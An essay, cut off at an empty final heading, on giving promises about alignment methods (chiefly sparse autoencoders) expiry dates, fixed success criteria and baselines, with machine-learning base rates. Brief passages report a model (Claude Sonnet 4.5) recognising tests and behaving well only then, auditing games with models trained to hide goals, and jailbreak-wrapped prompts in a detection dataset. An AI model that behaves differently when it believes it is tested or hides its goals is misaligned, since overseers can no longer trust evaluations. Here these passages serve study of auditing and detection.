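# Setting expiry dates and milestones for promises about alignment methods

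## What a promissory note on an alignment method is

An alignment method is a technique meant to make an AI system pursue what its developers intend, or to check whether it does. When a method fails a test, its supporters often answer that a later version will pass. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to study what goes on inside a language model, are a well-documented case. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers built on sparse autoencoders with simpler classifiers on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which introduced a newer version, accepted findings of this kind and argued that the technique needs a better design and a better training objective before it becomes reliable. Researchers have since proposed more versions, including *ClasSAE*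 (2026).

This kind of reply is a promissory note, a claim that a currently failing method will succeed once someone makes a specified change. Such claims sometimes come true. But while people wait to find out, the method uses money and researchers that could go to other methods, and someone has to decide how long to wait.

### The example in more detail

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and a single number seldom has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to reconstruct those activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, with a penalty for using many features at once. People then try to name each feature from the texts that activate it.

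A linear probe is simpler than an SAE. A researcher collects labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fits a simple classifier to the activations they produce. The probe needs labels and makes only one distinction, whereas an SAE finds many features without labels. In a comparison of the two, the probe is the baseline, the simplest or least resource-intensive alternative that a method must beat.

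Kantamneni and colleagues gave SAEs a reasonable chance to outperform other methods by including conditions where they expected a vocabulary of concepts to help: few training examples, imbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Where they could, they also simulated a practitioner's choice of tools by using validation data to pick the best method for each dataset, once with SAEs among the options and once without. With plentiful, balanced data, SAEs were chosen on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including them lowered the average score slightly. SAEs did not gain an advantage in the harder conditions either. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also found that SAEs ranked below other methods when it tried to detect harmful requests.

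### Popper's cheque

The word "promissory" entered this kind of dispute through the philosophy of mind. Karl Popper attacked the view that the mind is entirely physical in *Materialism Criticized*, a chapter of *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), which he wrote with the neurophysiologist John Eccles. By his account, some materialists had stopped defending that view as it stood. Instead, they predicted that as brain research advanced, people would talk less about thoughts and feelings and more about brain processes, until the old vocabulary disappeared as talk about witches had. Popper called this "promissory materialism".

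Popper's objection, in the section titled *The New Promissory Materialism*, is partly that the forecast had no support. Its supporters had not surveyed recent brain research or tried to answer the arguments against them. The best reply he could think of on their behalf was that all observation depends on theory and later theories have corrected well-tested earlier ones, so a future physical theory may correct what people now report about their own experience. Popper granted that this could happen but thought the reply too weak, because it relies only on the fact that no evidence is ever final, which someone could use just as well to doubt the existence of cats or elephants. He concluded that the materialist offers "a cheque drawn against his future prospects".

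Popper's complaint suggests a rough check for promises about research, which is to replace the method's name with that of any other failed method. "SAEs lost, but future SAEs may win" reads just as well after the swap, so it gives no reason to fund SAEs in particular. A more specific promise is that SAEs fail because narrow features swallow cases that belong to broader ones, and that a dictionary with a nested structure will reduce the problem. That claim is about SAEs and could turn out false, so Popper's complaint doesn't apply to it. The claim is roughly the argument for the Matryoshka SAE, a variant that Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind singled out as a hopeful sign in the March 2025 post announcing that they were cutting back on SAE research.

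A commercial promissory note names a debtor, a sum and a date, and a holder who isn't paid can go to court. A research promise creates no such debt. If future SAEs disappoint, the people who vouched for them may lose some reputation, but the funder's money and the researchers' years are already spent. A wrong forecast is also not in itself a moral failing, since the person who made it may have been honest and careful. An expiry date, on which support ends unless someone makes a fresh case, adds what research promises most obviously lack compared with commercial notes, a day when failure to deliver has consequences.

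### What the change is supposed to be

Promises about alignment methods usually rely on more scale, a new variant, a better test or help from future AI. The evidence that would count against a promise depends on which of these it relies on.

A promise that a method will improve with scale is the easiest kind to check, because researchers can try the method at several sizes and see whether the score that matters goes up. In October 2023, after extracting features from a small language model, Anthropic wrote in *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* that the next main obstacle, scaling to larger models, was "engineering rather than science". Others hoped that larger dictionaries would help, and researchers have since measured their effects. *SAEBench* (2025), which scores many sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs on a common set of measures, compared dictionaries of about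 4,000 to 65,000 features. Larger dictionaries generally improved reconstruction and automated ratings of how interpretable the features were, but most designs got worse at detecting concepts and separating them, though designs with a hierarchy of features were an exception on separation. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found that in every design tested, including Matryoshka, features in larger dictionaries fired less reliably on the texts they should respond to.

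A supporter can still reply that the larger SAEs in the *SAEBench* comparison may have needed more training data, since every SAE received the same amount. The reply is fair, and it is useful because it replaces a loose promise with the narrower, testable one that dictionary size and training data must grow together.

No single failure can refute the promise of a new variant, since there is always another variant. What can count against it is a run of variants that improve on the developers' own measures while the score on a downstream task, a job someone wants done for its own sake, stays where it was. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for exactly this. They ran eight SAE designs, published between October 2023 and December 2024, through their classification tests. Newer designs did slightly better, but the differences among individual results were much larger than the improvement and the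 trend was not statistically significant. I would not read that as proof of a dead end, and

 one exchange on a different task points the other way. A benchmark called AxBench reported that simple baselines beat SAEs at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations. As *Methodological disaster zone*, a humorous Stanford page, notes, a later paper claimed in its title that SAEs can outperform those baselines after all.

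In an online exchange about the DeepMind result, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not yield classifiers that generalise much better than ordinary probes, so losing to probes shows little about SAEs. He thought a fairer test would let people use what they understand about the features. For example, a person could find and switch off the features that track gender in a classifier meant to predict occupations, without any labelled data on gender. Because this promise came with a specific test, evidence could count against it, and simply deleting gendered words turned out to work well on the same task. Marks said this lowered his confidence that the approach would succeed on harder problems, though he still held that interpretability can help where labels are missing.

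A member of the DeepMind team replied to him that the verdict rested on several failed tasks, and that good uses should be easier to find if SAEs were as good as people had hoped. Repeated failures like these do count against a better-test promise, especially when the method's supporters picked some of the tests. Kantamneni and colleagues had themselves wanted tests in settings where the true features are known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built an artificial setting of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, and SAEs recovered 9% of the true features, though an artificial setting may be unlike a real model.

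Some supporters reject comparison with baselines altogether. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects that such comparisons select any method that beats the baseline, whether or not it produced any understanding. Anyone who takes this view needs to offer another measure, and Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, proposes some in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. One is to replace a model's activations with activations simulated from the proposed explanation, and check that the model performs as well as before. Gao concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest measures of this sort.

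Promises that depend on help from future AI are the hardest to check against evidence. A commenter under Gao's essay proposed calling an agenda promising if it could lead somewhere with ten years of effort, "plus maybe lots of AI labour". But more capable AI would improve the baselines too, so a supporter has to explain why its labour would help this method more than its rivals. Part of that explanation can already be tested. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, agents now carry out some interpretability investigations. A funder could give the same agents the method and the baseline, and repeat the comparison with each new generation of models. If the gap between the method and the baseline does not narrow, that is evidence against the promise.

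### The seven parts of a complete note

A promise that a funder can act on has seven parts. The table compares them with Anthropic's 2023 announcement, which, as is typical, includes few of them.

| Part | What the note should state | What Anthropic stated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Present failure | The test the method fails, and by how much against which baseline | Success on a small model only; no failed test |
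| Named fix | A change specific enough that an outsider can tell when someone has made it | Scaling up to frontier models |
| Success criterion | A test with a threshold, fixed before the result is known | A hope of monitoring and steering models; no test or threshold |
| Date | The day on which the test takes place | "Eventually" |
| Cost | Money, computing power and researchers' time up to that day | Nothing |
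| Judge | Who runs the test and who rules on the result | Nothing |
| On failure | What stops, shrinks or moves elsewhere | Nothing |

Nobody should expect a public announcement to name a judge, as a grant application might, but the gaps in this one are why people still dispute whether the promise came true. Developers did scale SAEs up to frontier models, and Google DeepMind's team agrees that nothing broke when they did. So the fix arrived on time, to the extent that the announcement set a schedule. But one reader can point to the working SAEs and another to the missing gains on useful tasks, and the announcement doesn't specify which result would count as keeping the promise.

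A complete promissory note can be short. In an invented example, a laboratory might write that SAEs lose to linear probes on a fixed set of datasets, but that making both the dictionary and the training data ten times larger will reverse this. The SAEs would have to win on at least half the datasets by the end of next June. The laboratory would assign two researchers and a stated computing budget to the attempt, and a group with no SAE publications would do the scoring. If the SAEs missed the target, the two researchers would move to another project.

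A commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to demands of this kind, arguing that researchers could hardly have stated the payoff of the most important breakthroughs beforehand. The commenter's examples are Newton and Darwin, who would have had to predict how their theories would change the world before they had the theories. This is a good reason not to ask every exploratory researcher for a complete note. The objection is weaker when a method has already failed at a job its supporters hoped it would do and they are asking for more money to fix it, because by then they have made a prediction. There is also a looser standard for early work. One participant in the 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* asked only for improving performance on some task or a clear argument that the research will eventually be useful, and worried about work that has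 neither.

### Stopping work on a method without disbelieving it

The last row of the table, what happens on failure, concerns what people do and doesn't commit anyone to a belief about whether the method could ever work. Suppose a team gives method A a 30% chance of success and method B a 50% chance, with the same cost and the same value if they succeed. The team should assign its next researcher to B but still say, if asked, that A may work.

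Google DeepMind's retreat from SAEs had this form. Smith and colleagues wrote that they were not committing to giving up on SAEs, and that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. They could imagine returning if they found an important and tractable direction, or if others made real progress on the core problems. In a later essay, the team explained that SAEs did not seem useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them, which is a judgement about how much to invest. Gao, by contrast, allows that a full understanding of neural networks "might not even be possible" but recommends pursuing it anyway because the benefit would be so large.

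People who confuse the two questions make mistakes in both directions. Supporters defend a method against cuts by showing that it might yet succeed, which the person making the cuts may never have denied. Sceptics who have moved their money start to treat the method as refuted and stop looking at new results. The philosophers Imre Lakatos and Paul Feyerabend disagreed about whether reason can ever compel a scientist to abandon a research programme. A funder can let a note expire without settling that dispute, provided the terms for reopening the note are also written down.

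## Writing success criteria before the results are in

An expiry date only helps if people can agree, when it arrives, on whether the method did what was promised. Agreeing is easier if they wrote down the success criterion before anyone knew the result. Afterwards, supporters can nearly always find a reason the test was unfair, and critics can find a reason a success was trivial.

A success criterion should specify five things. It should name a downstream task, because a method can improve on its own internal metrics and still be useless. It should include a strong baseline, because beating a weak one proves little. It should set a threshold, so that nobody has to argue afterwards about whether a result was close enough. It should require held-out data, meaning data that nobody used to build the method or choose among versions of it. And it should set a date for the test, because otherwise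 supporters can always reply that it is too early. SAE researchers have got several of these wrong, and some have explained how.

### Google DeepMind's test

In March 2025 Smith and colleagues reported on whether SAEs help to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already make some easier new task possible. They wanted a task that people outside interpretability care about and on which SAEs might have an advantage. They thought any advantage would appear on prompts unlike the training data, because a linear probe can use any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones, while a probe restricted to a few SAE features should have to rely on the concepts that matter.

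The training set mixed harmful requests from one public collection with harmless instructions from another. The team wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are texts meant to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. It also made some harmful-looking requests innocent, for example by asking only for the text's word count. The team kept two jailbreaks and two of the innocent rewordings out of training and combined them with prompts from other sources to build the unfamiliar test set. The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set 1,014 and the unfamiliar set 3,850. The activations came from Gemma 2 9B, an openly available Google model.

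The score was the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Linear probes scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features could, and they did well on new prompts of the familiar kind. But they were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This lowered the score by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the reconstruction lost information that mattered mainly where the team hoped the SAE would help.

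Smith and colleagues called the result disheartening but not enough by itself to change course. Together with other groups' failures at probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, it led them to give SAE research lower priority in favour of work such as comparing versions of a model and studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive.

The test's weak point was its threshold. The team described a good result as beating the baseline, or coming close to it while working in a different way, but did not say how close. Probes with five or more features came fairly close. In an exchange that Marks copied into the comments, Neel Nanda, a co-author of the post, said his team disagreed about how much the result should count. He would have accepted a score slightly lower than the baseline's, but thought the actual gap meant the SAEs had missed the concept. If the team had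 fixed a tolerance of, say, 0.01 beforehand, its members could still have argued about what the result meant, but not about whether the SAEs had passed.

### How a baseline can be weak

An Anthropic team had earlier found a slight advantage for SAEs at detecting biology-related misuse. Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't find the same advantage, and they attribute the difference mostly to the baseline.

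Anthropic's SAE classifier used the highest value that each feature reached anywhere in the prompt, and the baseline did the same with the raw activations. A single number in the raw activations has no particular meaning, so its highest value is not very informative. Kantamneni and colleagues first compared probes that looked only at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each prompt, and SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When they let the SAE probes use the whole prompt but left the baseline unchanged, SAE probes won on 19.6%. Then they gave the baseline a sensible way to use the whole prompt too, a small probe that learns which tokens to weigh most, and the figure fell to 8.7%. The SAE probes had not got worse between the last two comparisons, so reporting only the 19.6% would have been accurate but misleading.

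Held-out data protect against a similar mistake. SAEs come in many sizes and settings, and a researcher who builds probes from all of them and reports the best test score will find some winners by luck, so Kantamneni and colleagues chose their methods on validation data.

### Scores that rise without any gain in use

For much of 2024, SAE researchers did not use tests like these. They measured how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations for a given number of active features, and how well people or language models could describe the features. An SAE can do well on both measures without having found anything the model learned.

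In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models with between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with the learned weights replaced by random numbers. They had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE, then checked how well the descriptions predicted where the features were active. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the random copies scored about as well as the trained models, and reconstruction scores were also similar. A control in which every token became fresh random noise scored near chance, so the measure wasn't simply broken.

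The trained models and their random copies did differ in the variety of tokens that activate a feature. In trained models, features in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of abstract concepts. In random copies, most features respond to only one token or a few. A feature that fires on one word is easy to describe, so it gets a high score. Heap and colleagues allow that a random network still passes on the structure of its input text, and that an SAE may describe this structure faithfully. But describing that structure doesn't explain what a model has learned. They recommend keeping the usual scores as partial evidence and adding a random network as a routine baseline.

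Smith and colleagues described an even simpler way for an SAE to get a good score. A few unreadable features could do all the reconstruction while thousands of others each respond to one specific pair of words. The average feature would then be easy to interpret, even though the SAE would be worthless. They suggested weighting each feature by how often it is active, which removes this particular loophole.

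*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's account of its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), is the best evidence that setting success criteria in advance matters in practice. The team wrote that it had made significant tactical errors by tracking reconstruction and sparsity. Its designs improved on these measures, but nobody could say what a lower but still imperfect error meant for anything people wanted to do. The team judged that, in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 results, it had learned little about its original question, whether SAEs could provide an interpretable version of any activation.

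AI agents may make this worse, since they can now make the improvements themselves. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Anthropic's model Claude turned an algorithm from a 2010 paper into a new SAE design and gained a few percentage points on an artificial benchmark. According to the post, nobody has yet verified how well the gains carry over to SAEs on real language models. When an internal score is easy to compute and an agent can keep optimising it, a funder should expect many improvements of this kind, and should give them little weight until they also improve results on a downstream task.

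A downstream task can also become a score that only compares versions of a method. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues automated Marks's task of removing cues such as gender from a classifier, and used it to grade SAEs. That task is closer to practical use than reconstruction error is. But deleting gendered words already does well on it, so a higher score shows that one SAE beats another, not that either is worth using.

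### What losing to a baseline shows

In the comments on DeepMind's post, Marks argued that a strong baseline can lead to two separate conclusions: that the task was easier than people had thought, so doing it with SAEs was never much evidence for SAEs, or that interpretability of any kind is needed less often than people had hoped. He counted a linear probe as a non-interpretability baseline as long as people use it only to classify and don't study the direction it finds. On this view, SAEs doing worse than a probe at detecting harmful intent should lower one's opinion of interpretability in general more than one's opinion of SAEs relative to other interpretability methods.

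Nanda disagreed in part, arguing that people want to detect harmful intent, so a tool that misses it has a problem whether the SAE is bad or the model has no such single concept. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the post, accepted the broader conclusion and said he had lowered his view of interpretability as well, though he still thought SAEs were doing poorly for the investment they had received.

Some of this disagreement comes from different ideas of what interpretability is for. Marks guessed that only about 35% of its value lies in discovering problems nobody anticipated. He put most of the value in cases where people know what they want to detect but can't collect examples that isolate it, such as telling apart a model that reports what it thinks is true from one that reports what it thinks the human believes. DeepMind's test had thousands of labelled examples, conditions that should suit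 a linear probe best. Someone replying to Marks doubted that the missing-data problem would arise often if people put as much effort into making data as into interpretability. Researchers could test this by giving one team that makes data and another that uses interpretability the same hard case and number of hours.

### Auditing games

A 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues suits SAEs better. One group of researchers fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to find it. SAEs helped with the search, and Google DeepMind counts extracting a hidden goal among the method's real successes. The exercise has much of what a good criterion needs, because only the organisers know the right answer and the searchers can't train a probe for a goal they haven't thought of.

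But Marks reported that semantic search, a simple baseline that looks through the training data by meaning instead of exact words, also did well in the same exercise. He concluded that people can understand training data without interpretability more easily than he had realised. Outside auditors often can't see a company's training data, though, so the comparison might come out differently for them. A criterion for auditing tools should therefore state what access the auditor will have.

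A later audit concerned a problem that nobody had planted. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. According to Google DeepMind, the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. In this audit, the researchers already knew what they were looking for. The two audits fit the DeepMind team's current view that SAEs are good for finding things nobody thought to look for, and that a purpose-built dataset is better once there is a clear target.

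### Forecasts as criteria

An outsider can also write the criteria. In May 2024 the AI researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions, each with a probability, about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would contain. He gave 99% to experiments in which people judge features by eye, 95% to edits of the model with hand-picked features, and 80% to a hand-picked demonstration of some useful kind of task. He gave the other seven between 5% and 25%. Most of these required SAEs to do a practical job, such as removing a harmful behaviour or flagging unusual inputs, about as well as established techniques.

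After the paper came out later that month, Casper (2024) judged in *EIS XIII* that Anthropic had done the first three things and none of the other seven. He added 1 − *p* points for each thing that happened and subtracted *p* points for each that didn't, where *p* was the probability he had given it, for a total of −0.74. He said the paper had underperformed his expectations, and he began to worry that Anthropic's interpretability work might be better explained as "safety washing" (winning favor with the public and governments) than as practical safety work.

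The arithmetic supports only a mild version of this. Under Casper's rule, the total is the number of things that happened minus the number he expected, here 3 − 3.74. The probabilities of the seven harder items add up to 1, so he expected one of them to come true on average. If the seven were independent, his own numbers gave about a one in three chance that none would. The absence of a competitive result was still worth pointing out, but it should not have changed his views much.

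The forecasts were good criteria, though, because they were specific, public and early, and anyone could check the scoring. When a commenter asked why Anthropic's steering examples didn't count as a practical task, Casper could point out that Anthropic had chosen the edits after seeing which features looked promising, and hadn't compared them with any other technique. He suggested starting from a list of edits fixed in advance. The weakest part was the date, "the next paper", because a team decides when to publish and how much to include. A commenter also noted that Anthropic had shown that SAEs work on a large model, an experiment that independent researchers can't run, and that others could do the comparisons later.

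A question on the prediction-market site Manifold, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, then set a deadline of 26 May 2025 and required a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. It resolved to "no". The market's creator had presumed that answer and left a short time for objections. Three items were already done, so a "yes" needed five of the remaining seven, and a few of those could have happened despite the "no".

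Since then, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) have claimed in *Steering LLMs?* that SAEs can beat AxBench's steering baselines after all. This is closer to what Casper wanted than Anthropic's 2024 demonstrations were, because other people designed the benchmark. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) uses SAE features to forecast how the effects of further training will carry over to other subject areas, a use that was not on Casper's list. A fixed list can miss successes like this, which is a reason to let supporters propose a new criterion at renewal, as long as they do so before running the test.

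### Proxy tasks and time limits

Google DeepMind's essay proposes a routine based on lessons from SAEs. A team first picks a "North Star", a meaningful intermediate goal on the way to advanced AI going well. It then picks a proxy task that can be measured on today's models and tracks progress towards the goal. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, the goal would be to stop future models from acting differently under test, and the proxy task would be to suppress this behaviour in a current model. The essay suggests that the team choose another task if success on this one would not convince it that it had moved closer to the goal.

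Researchers can also start from curiosity, but with a time limit. The DeepMind team aims for two weeks, then looks for a proxy task that could validate whatever it has found. If it can't find one, it moves on. This is a small-scale expiry date, and little is lost if it cuts off something good, since a two-week-old idea is easy to pick up again. The essay also advises trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or probing, and designing new ones only if those fail. A team that works this way knows how strong the baseline is before it puts work into a new method.

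Some defenders of ambitious reverse-engineering, which aims at a near-complete account of how a network works, prefer measures like Gao's that don't refer to a practical task. In the comments under DeepMind's post, Tom McGrath defended training models to interpret other models, arguing that learning without labels is the only way to learn something new. Another participant replied to the commenter who brought up Newton and Darwin that the vast majority of progress comes from more incremental work.

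Much of this depends on whether partial understanding is already useful. Marks thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful now. If he is right, a promising method will pass modest tests along the way, and one that keeps failing them probably isn't promising. But some people valued SAEs as a step towards an exhaustive list of a model's features, which they could then check for anything dangerous. A list that covers 90% of the features may be of very little use for this, since the dangerous one could be in the missing 10%. Someone with this plan should expect failures on practical tasks until quite late, and a funder would learn little from those failures.

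Google DeepMind calls ambitious work one bet among several, but wants funders and researchers to judge it by results on tasks instead of by approximation error. It argues that long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps, even if advanced AI is 20 years away. Its proxy tasks can also test understanding. For example, a researcher who claims to know why a model deceives could predict the smallest prompt change that would stop the deception, then try it. An ambitious programme could accept such criteria without claiming that it will produce a better classifier next year.

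### How a bad test ends a good method

A nearly perfect baseline leaves almost no room for improvement. DeepMind's linear probes scored 0.999, so even the best possible SAE could have done little more than tie. It would help to compare SAEs, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda do, with feature dictionaries that researchers build with full knowledge of the concepts relevant to a task. If such a dictionary doesn't beat the linear probe either, the task cannot distinguish a good SAE from a bad one, and the funder should find another task before spending any money.

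The labels used to score a method may be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that responded to ungrammatical sentences and tested it on a standard dataset of sentences that people had labeled as grammatical or not. The feature often didn't match the labels. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from about a quarter of the original labels. On those sentences, the single feature did considerably better than the ordinary probe. Scoring against the original labels therefore penalized the feature where it was probably right.

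A test can also measure the wrong kind of success. One commenter on DeepMind's post argued that an SAE might have found the model's own concept of harm, which differs slightly from the dataset's, and that the model's version is the one that matters for interpretability. The commenter suggested using the SAE probe to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, instead of whether a person would call the prompt harmful. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes groups of SAE features that together trace a curved shape in a model's activations, with each feature covering only a fragment. A test that allowed only one feature per concept would fail such an SAE, even if the group had captured the concept.

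Small samples can also make a better method fail its test. Suppose a new detector catches 70% of harmful prompts, the baseline catches 60%, and a funder requires a lead of five percentage points. With 100 test prompts per method, the new detector would miss that margin by chance about 23% of the time. With 2,000 prompts per method, it would miss less than 0.1% of the time. But if the funder sets the margin at ten points, equal to the true advantage, the detector would fail about half the time regardless of the number of prompts. So the margin has to be smaller than the gain supporters actually expect, but large enough to justify the cost of the method.

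### A worked note

The promise that better SAEs will detect hidden intent could mean the AI model's intent or its users'. For the model's intent, a suitable test would be an auditing game with a planted goal. The invented note below is about users who disguise a harmful purpose, which a company would want to detect anyway.

| Part | The note |
|---|---|
| Present failure | SAE probes lose to linear probes on harmful prompts unlike the training data |
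| Named fix | SAEs with nested dictionaries and ten times as much chat data in training |
| Success criterion | On 2,000 prompts that disguise a harmful purpose, a team using SAEs catches at least 5 percentage points more than a team that may use anything else. Both detectors may flag at most 1 in 1,000 harmless prompts |
| Date | 30 June 2027 |
| Cost | Two researchers per team for six months, with equal computing budgets |
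| Judge | A group with no SAE publications, which writes the test prompts, keeps them secret and runs both detectors |
| On failure | The SAE team moves to other work. The note reopens if an outside group reports a win on a comparable task |

The baseline is whatever a competent team can build without SAEs, which might be a probe that reads the whole prompt or just a language model asked whether the user is hiding something. This way, nobody can object afterwards that the baseline was weak. The SAE team may also use any ordinary technique alongside its SAEs, so the SAEs only have to improve the results, not beat the baseline alone.

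Both teams start from the same raw data and clean it separately. DeepMind's researchers used SAE features to discover that only the harmless half of an early dataset contained questions. They corrected this for every method, so the linear probes also benefited from the discovery. Under the note, a discovery like this counts in favor of the team that made it.

The limit on false alarms replaces the ranking score, which the linear probes had nearly maxed out. It also better reflects real use, since a service that handles a million harmless prompts a day would still have about a thousand false alarms to review. To measure a rate this low, the judge needs perhaps 100,000 harmless prompts, which would allow about a hundred false alarms. Before the six months begin, the judge also runs an ordinary linear probe on a sample of the disguised prompts. If the probe catches more than 80% or fewer than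 20%, the judge rewrites the prompts, because a test that is too easy or too hard will not separate the teams.

One remaining flaw is that the teams differ in skill as well as in tools. A laboratory with enough money could run two teams of each kind. It should also write down beforehand how it will interpret a loss by the SAE team. If the team without SAEs wins by asking a language model to read the prompts, then on Marks's argument the result counts against using interpretability for this job at all, and the money should not simply go to the next kind of dictionary.

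## How often such promises are kept in machine learning

A funder with a complete note knows what will count as success but not how likely it is. One way to estimate the likelihood is to use a base rate, the share of similar past cases that turned out a given way. Alignment research is too young to have many finished cases, so it makes sense to start with the rest of machine learning. The base rate depends heavily on the reference class, the set of past cases being counted. Two famous successes suggest that patience is worthwhile, but most of the improvements that researchers have re-tested on equal terms shrank or vanished.

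### Neural networks from 1969 to 2012

Supporters of a struggling method often point to neural networks, which critics wrote off decades before they succeeded. In 1958 *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected machines based on the perceptron, an early neural network by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, to walk, talk and be conscious of their own existence. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their book *Perceptrons* that such networks, which had only one layer of adjustable connections, couldn't compute some simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. More layers would remove this limit, but there was no widely known way to train them, and Minsky and Papert's intuition was that the extension would be "sterile".

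In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a training method that works out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. By the late 1990s a network built by Yann LeCun and colleagues was reading more than 10% of the cheques in the United States. Wider success came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network in the ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs. The right answer was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

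People who believed that networks with several layers could learn waited 17 years after *Perceptrons* for the backpropagation paper. People who believed that such networks would beat other approaches on hard problems waited another 26 years, or 43 in all. A ten-year expiry date set in 1969 would have ended support in 1979, with little to justify a renewal. Any rule for stopping will sometimes end support for an idea that later succeeds.

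Still, this case supports patience less than it seems to. Krizhevsky's network needed 1.2 million labelled photographs and two graphics processors, and nobody could have named that fix in 1969. After 1986, supporters could point to jobs that people wanted done, such as reading cheques, so a funder who reviewed the work every few years would have had some reason to continue. Supporting the work also cost little. Few researchers worked on neural networks for much of this time, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began backing Hinton and like-minded researchers in 2004 with a small programme. This history doesn't show how long to support a method that occupies a large share of a field's researchers.

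### Language models and scale

The promise that language models would improve with size was kept much sooner. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls smoothly as developers add parameters, text and computing power. When developers balanced these well, the loss was roughly proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the computing power cut the loss by about 11%. Three years later, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used as little as one ten-thousandth of the computing power.

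Part of the 2020 recipe was wrong. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. They also found that a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on more text, could beat one with 280 billion that took about the same computing power to train. The correction made scaling work better, so the broad forecast still held.

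Lower loss is worth paying for only if models also get better at tasks people care about. They often did, and quickly. In November 2023, David Rein and colleagues published *GPQA*, a set of difficult science questions on which their best GPT-4 system scored 39% and experts in the relevant field scored 65%. Less than a year later, OpenAI's o1 model scored about 78% on the hardest subset, more than the experts OpenAI had recruited for comparison. During 2025, several models passed 85%. OpenAI had also trained o1 differently, rewarding it for reasoning its way to correct answers, so size alone doesn't explain the jump.

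Scaling was easier to believe in than neural networks had been because anyone with a modest budget could first check the curve at small sizes, and supporters didn't have to explain away a long run of failures. When a model failed at a task, the claim that a larger one would pass was still a promise, but scaling already had a good record.

### When someone else re-runs the comparison

Most promises in machine learning are smaller claims that a new variant beats the standard method. In several areas, other researchers have re-run many such variants under the same conditions, which gives a better idea of how often these promises are kept than two famous stories do.

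Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, for uses such as image search. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) re-ran 14 methods published between 2006 and 2019, using the same network for all of them and tuning each one on data separate from the test set. Many papers had reported improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006. In the re-test, accuracy barely improved from the oldest methods to the newest. On one standard dataset, the contrastive loss put a correct match first for 68.1% of queries, more than any of the newer methods. On the other two datasets, the best newer method beat it by 3.7 and 3.1 percentage points.

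The old method had scored poorly because researchers had tested it badly. Some of the low scores seem to come from a 2016 paper whose implementation used only a tiny fraction of the information in each batch of images. Most later papers cited those scores instead of rerunning the old method. Musgrave and colleagues also found that most papers had chosen their settings by looking at the test data, which by itself can make scores rise steadily.

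Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, found much the same for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Researchers had proposed many new training objectives for GANs, but with the same architecture and enough tuning, most reached similar scores, and none consistently beat a version from the original GAN paper. In 2018, however, Andrew Brock, Jeff Donahue and Karen Simonyan trained much larger GANs on larger batches and raised the best score on a standard measure of image quality from 52.5 to 166.5. Someone who had promised better GANs would have been right to rely on scale rather than on a better objective.

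### Optimisers and Transformers, tested twice

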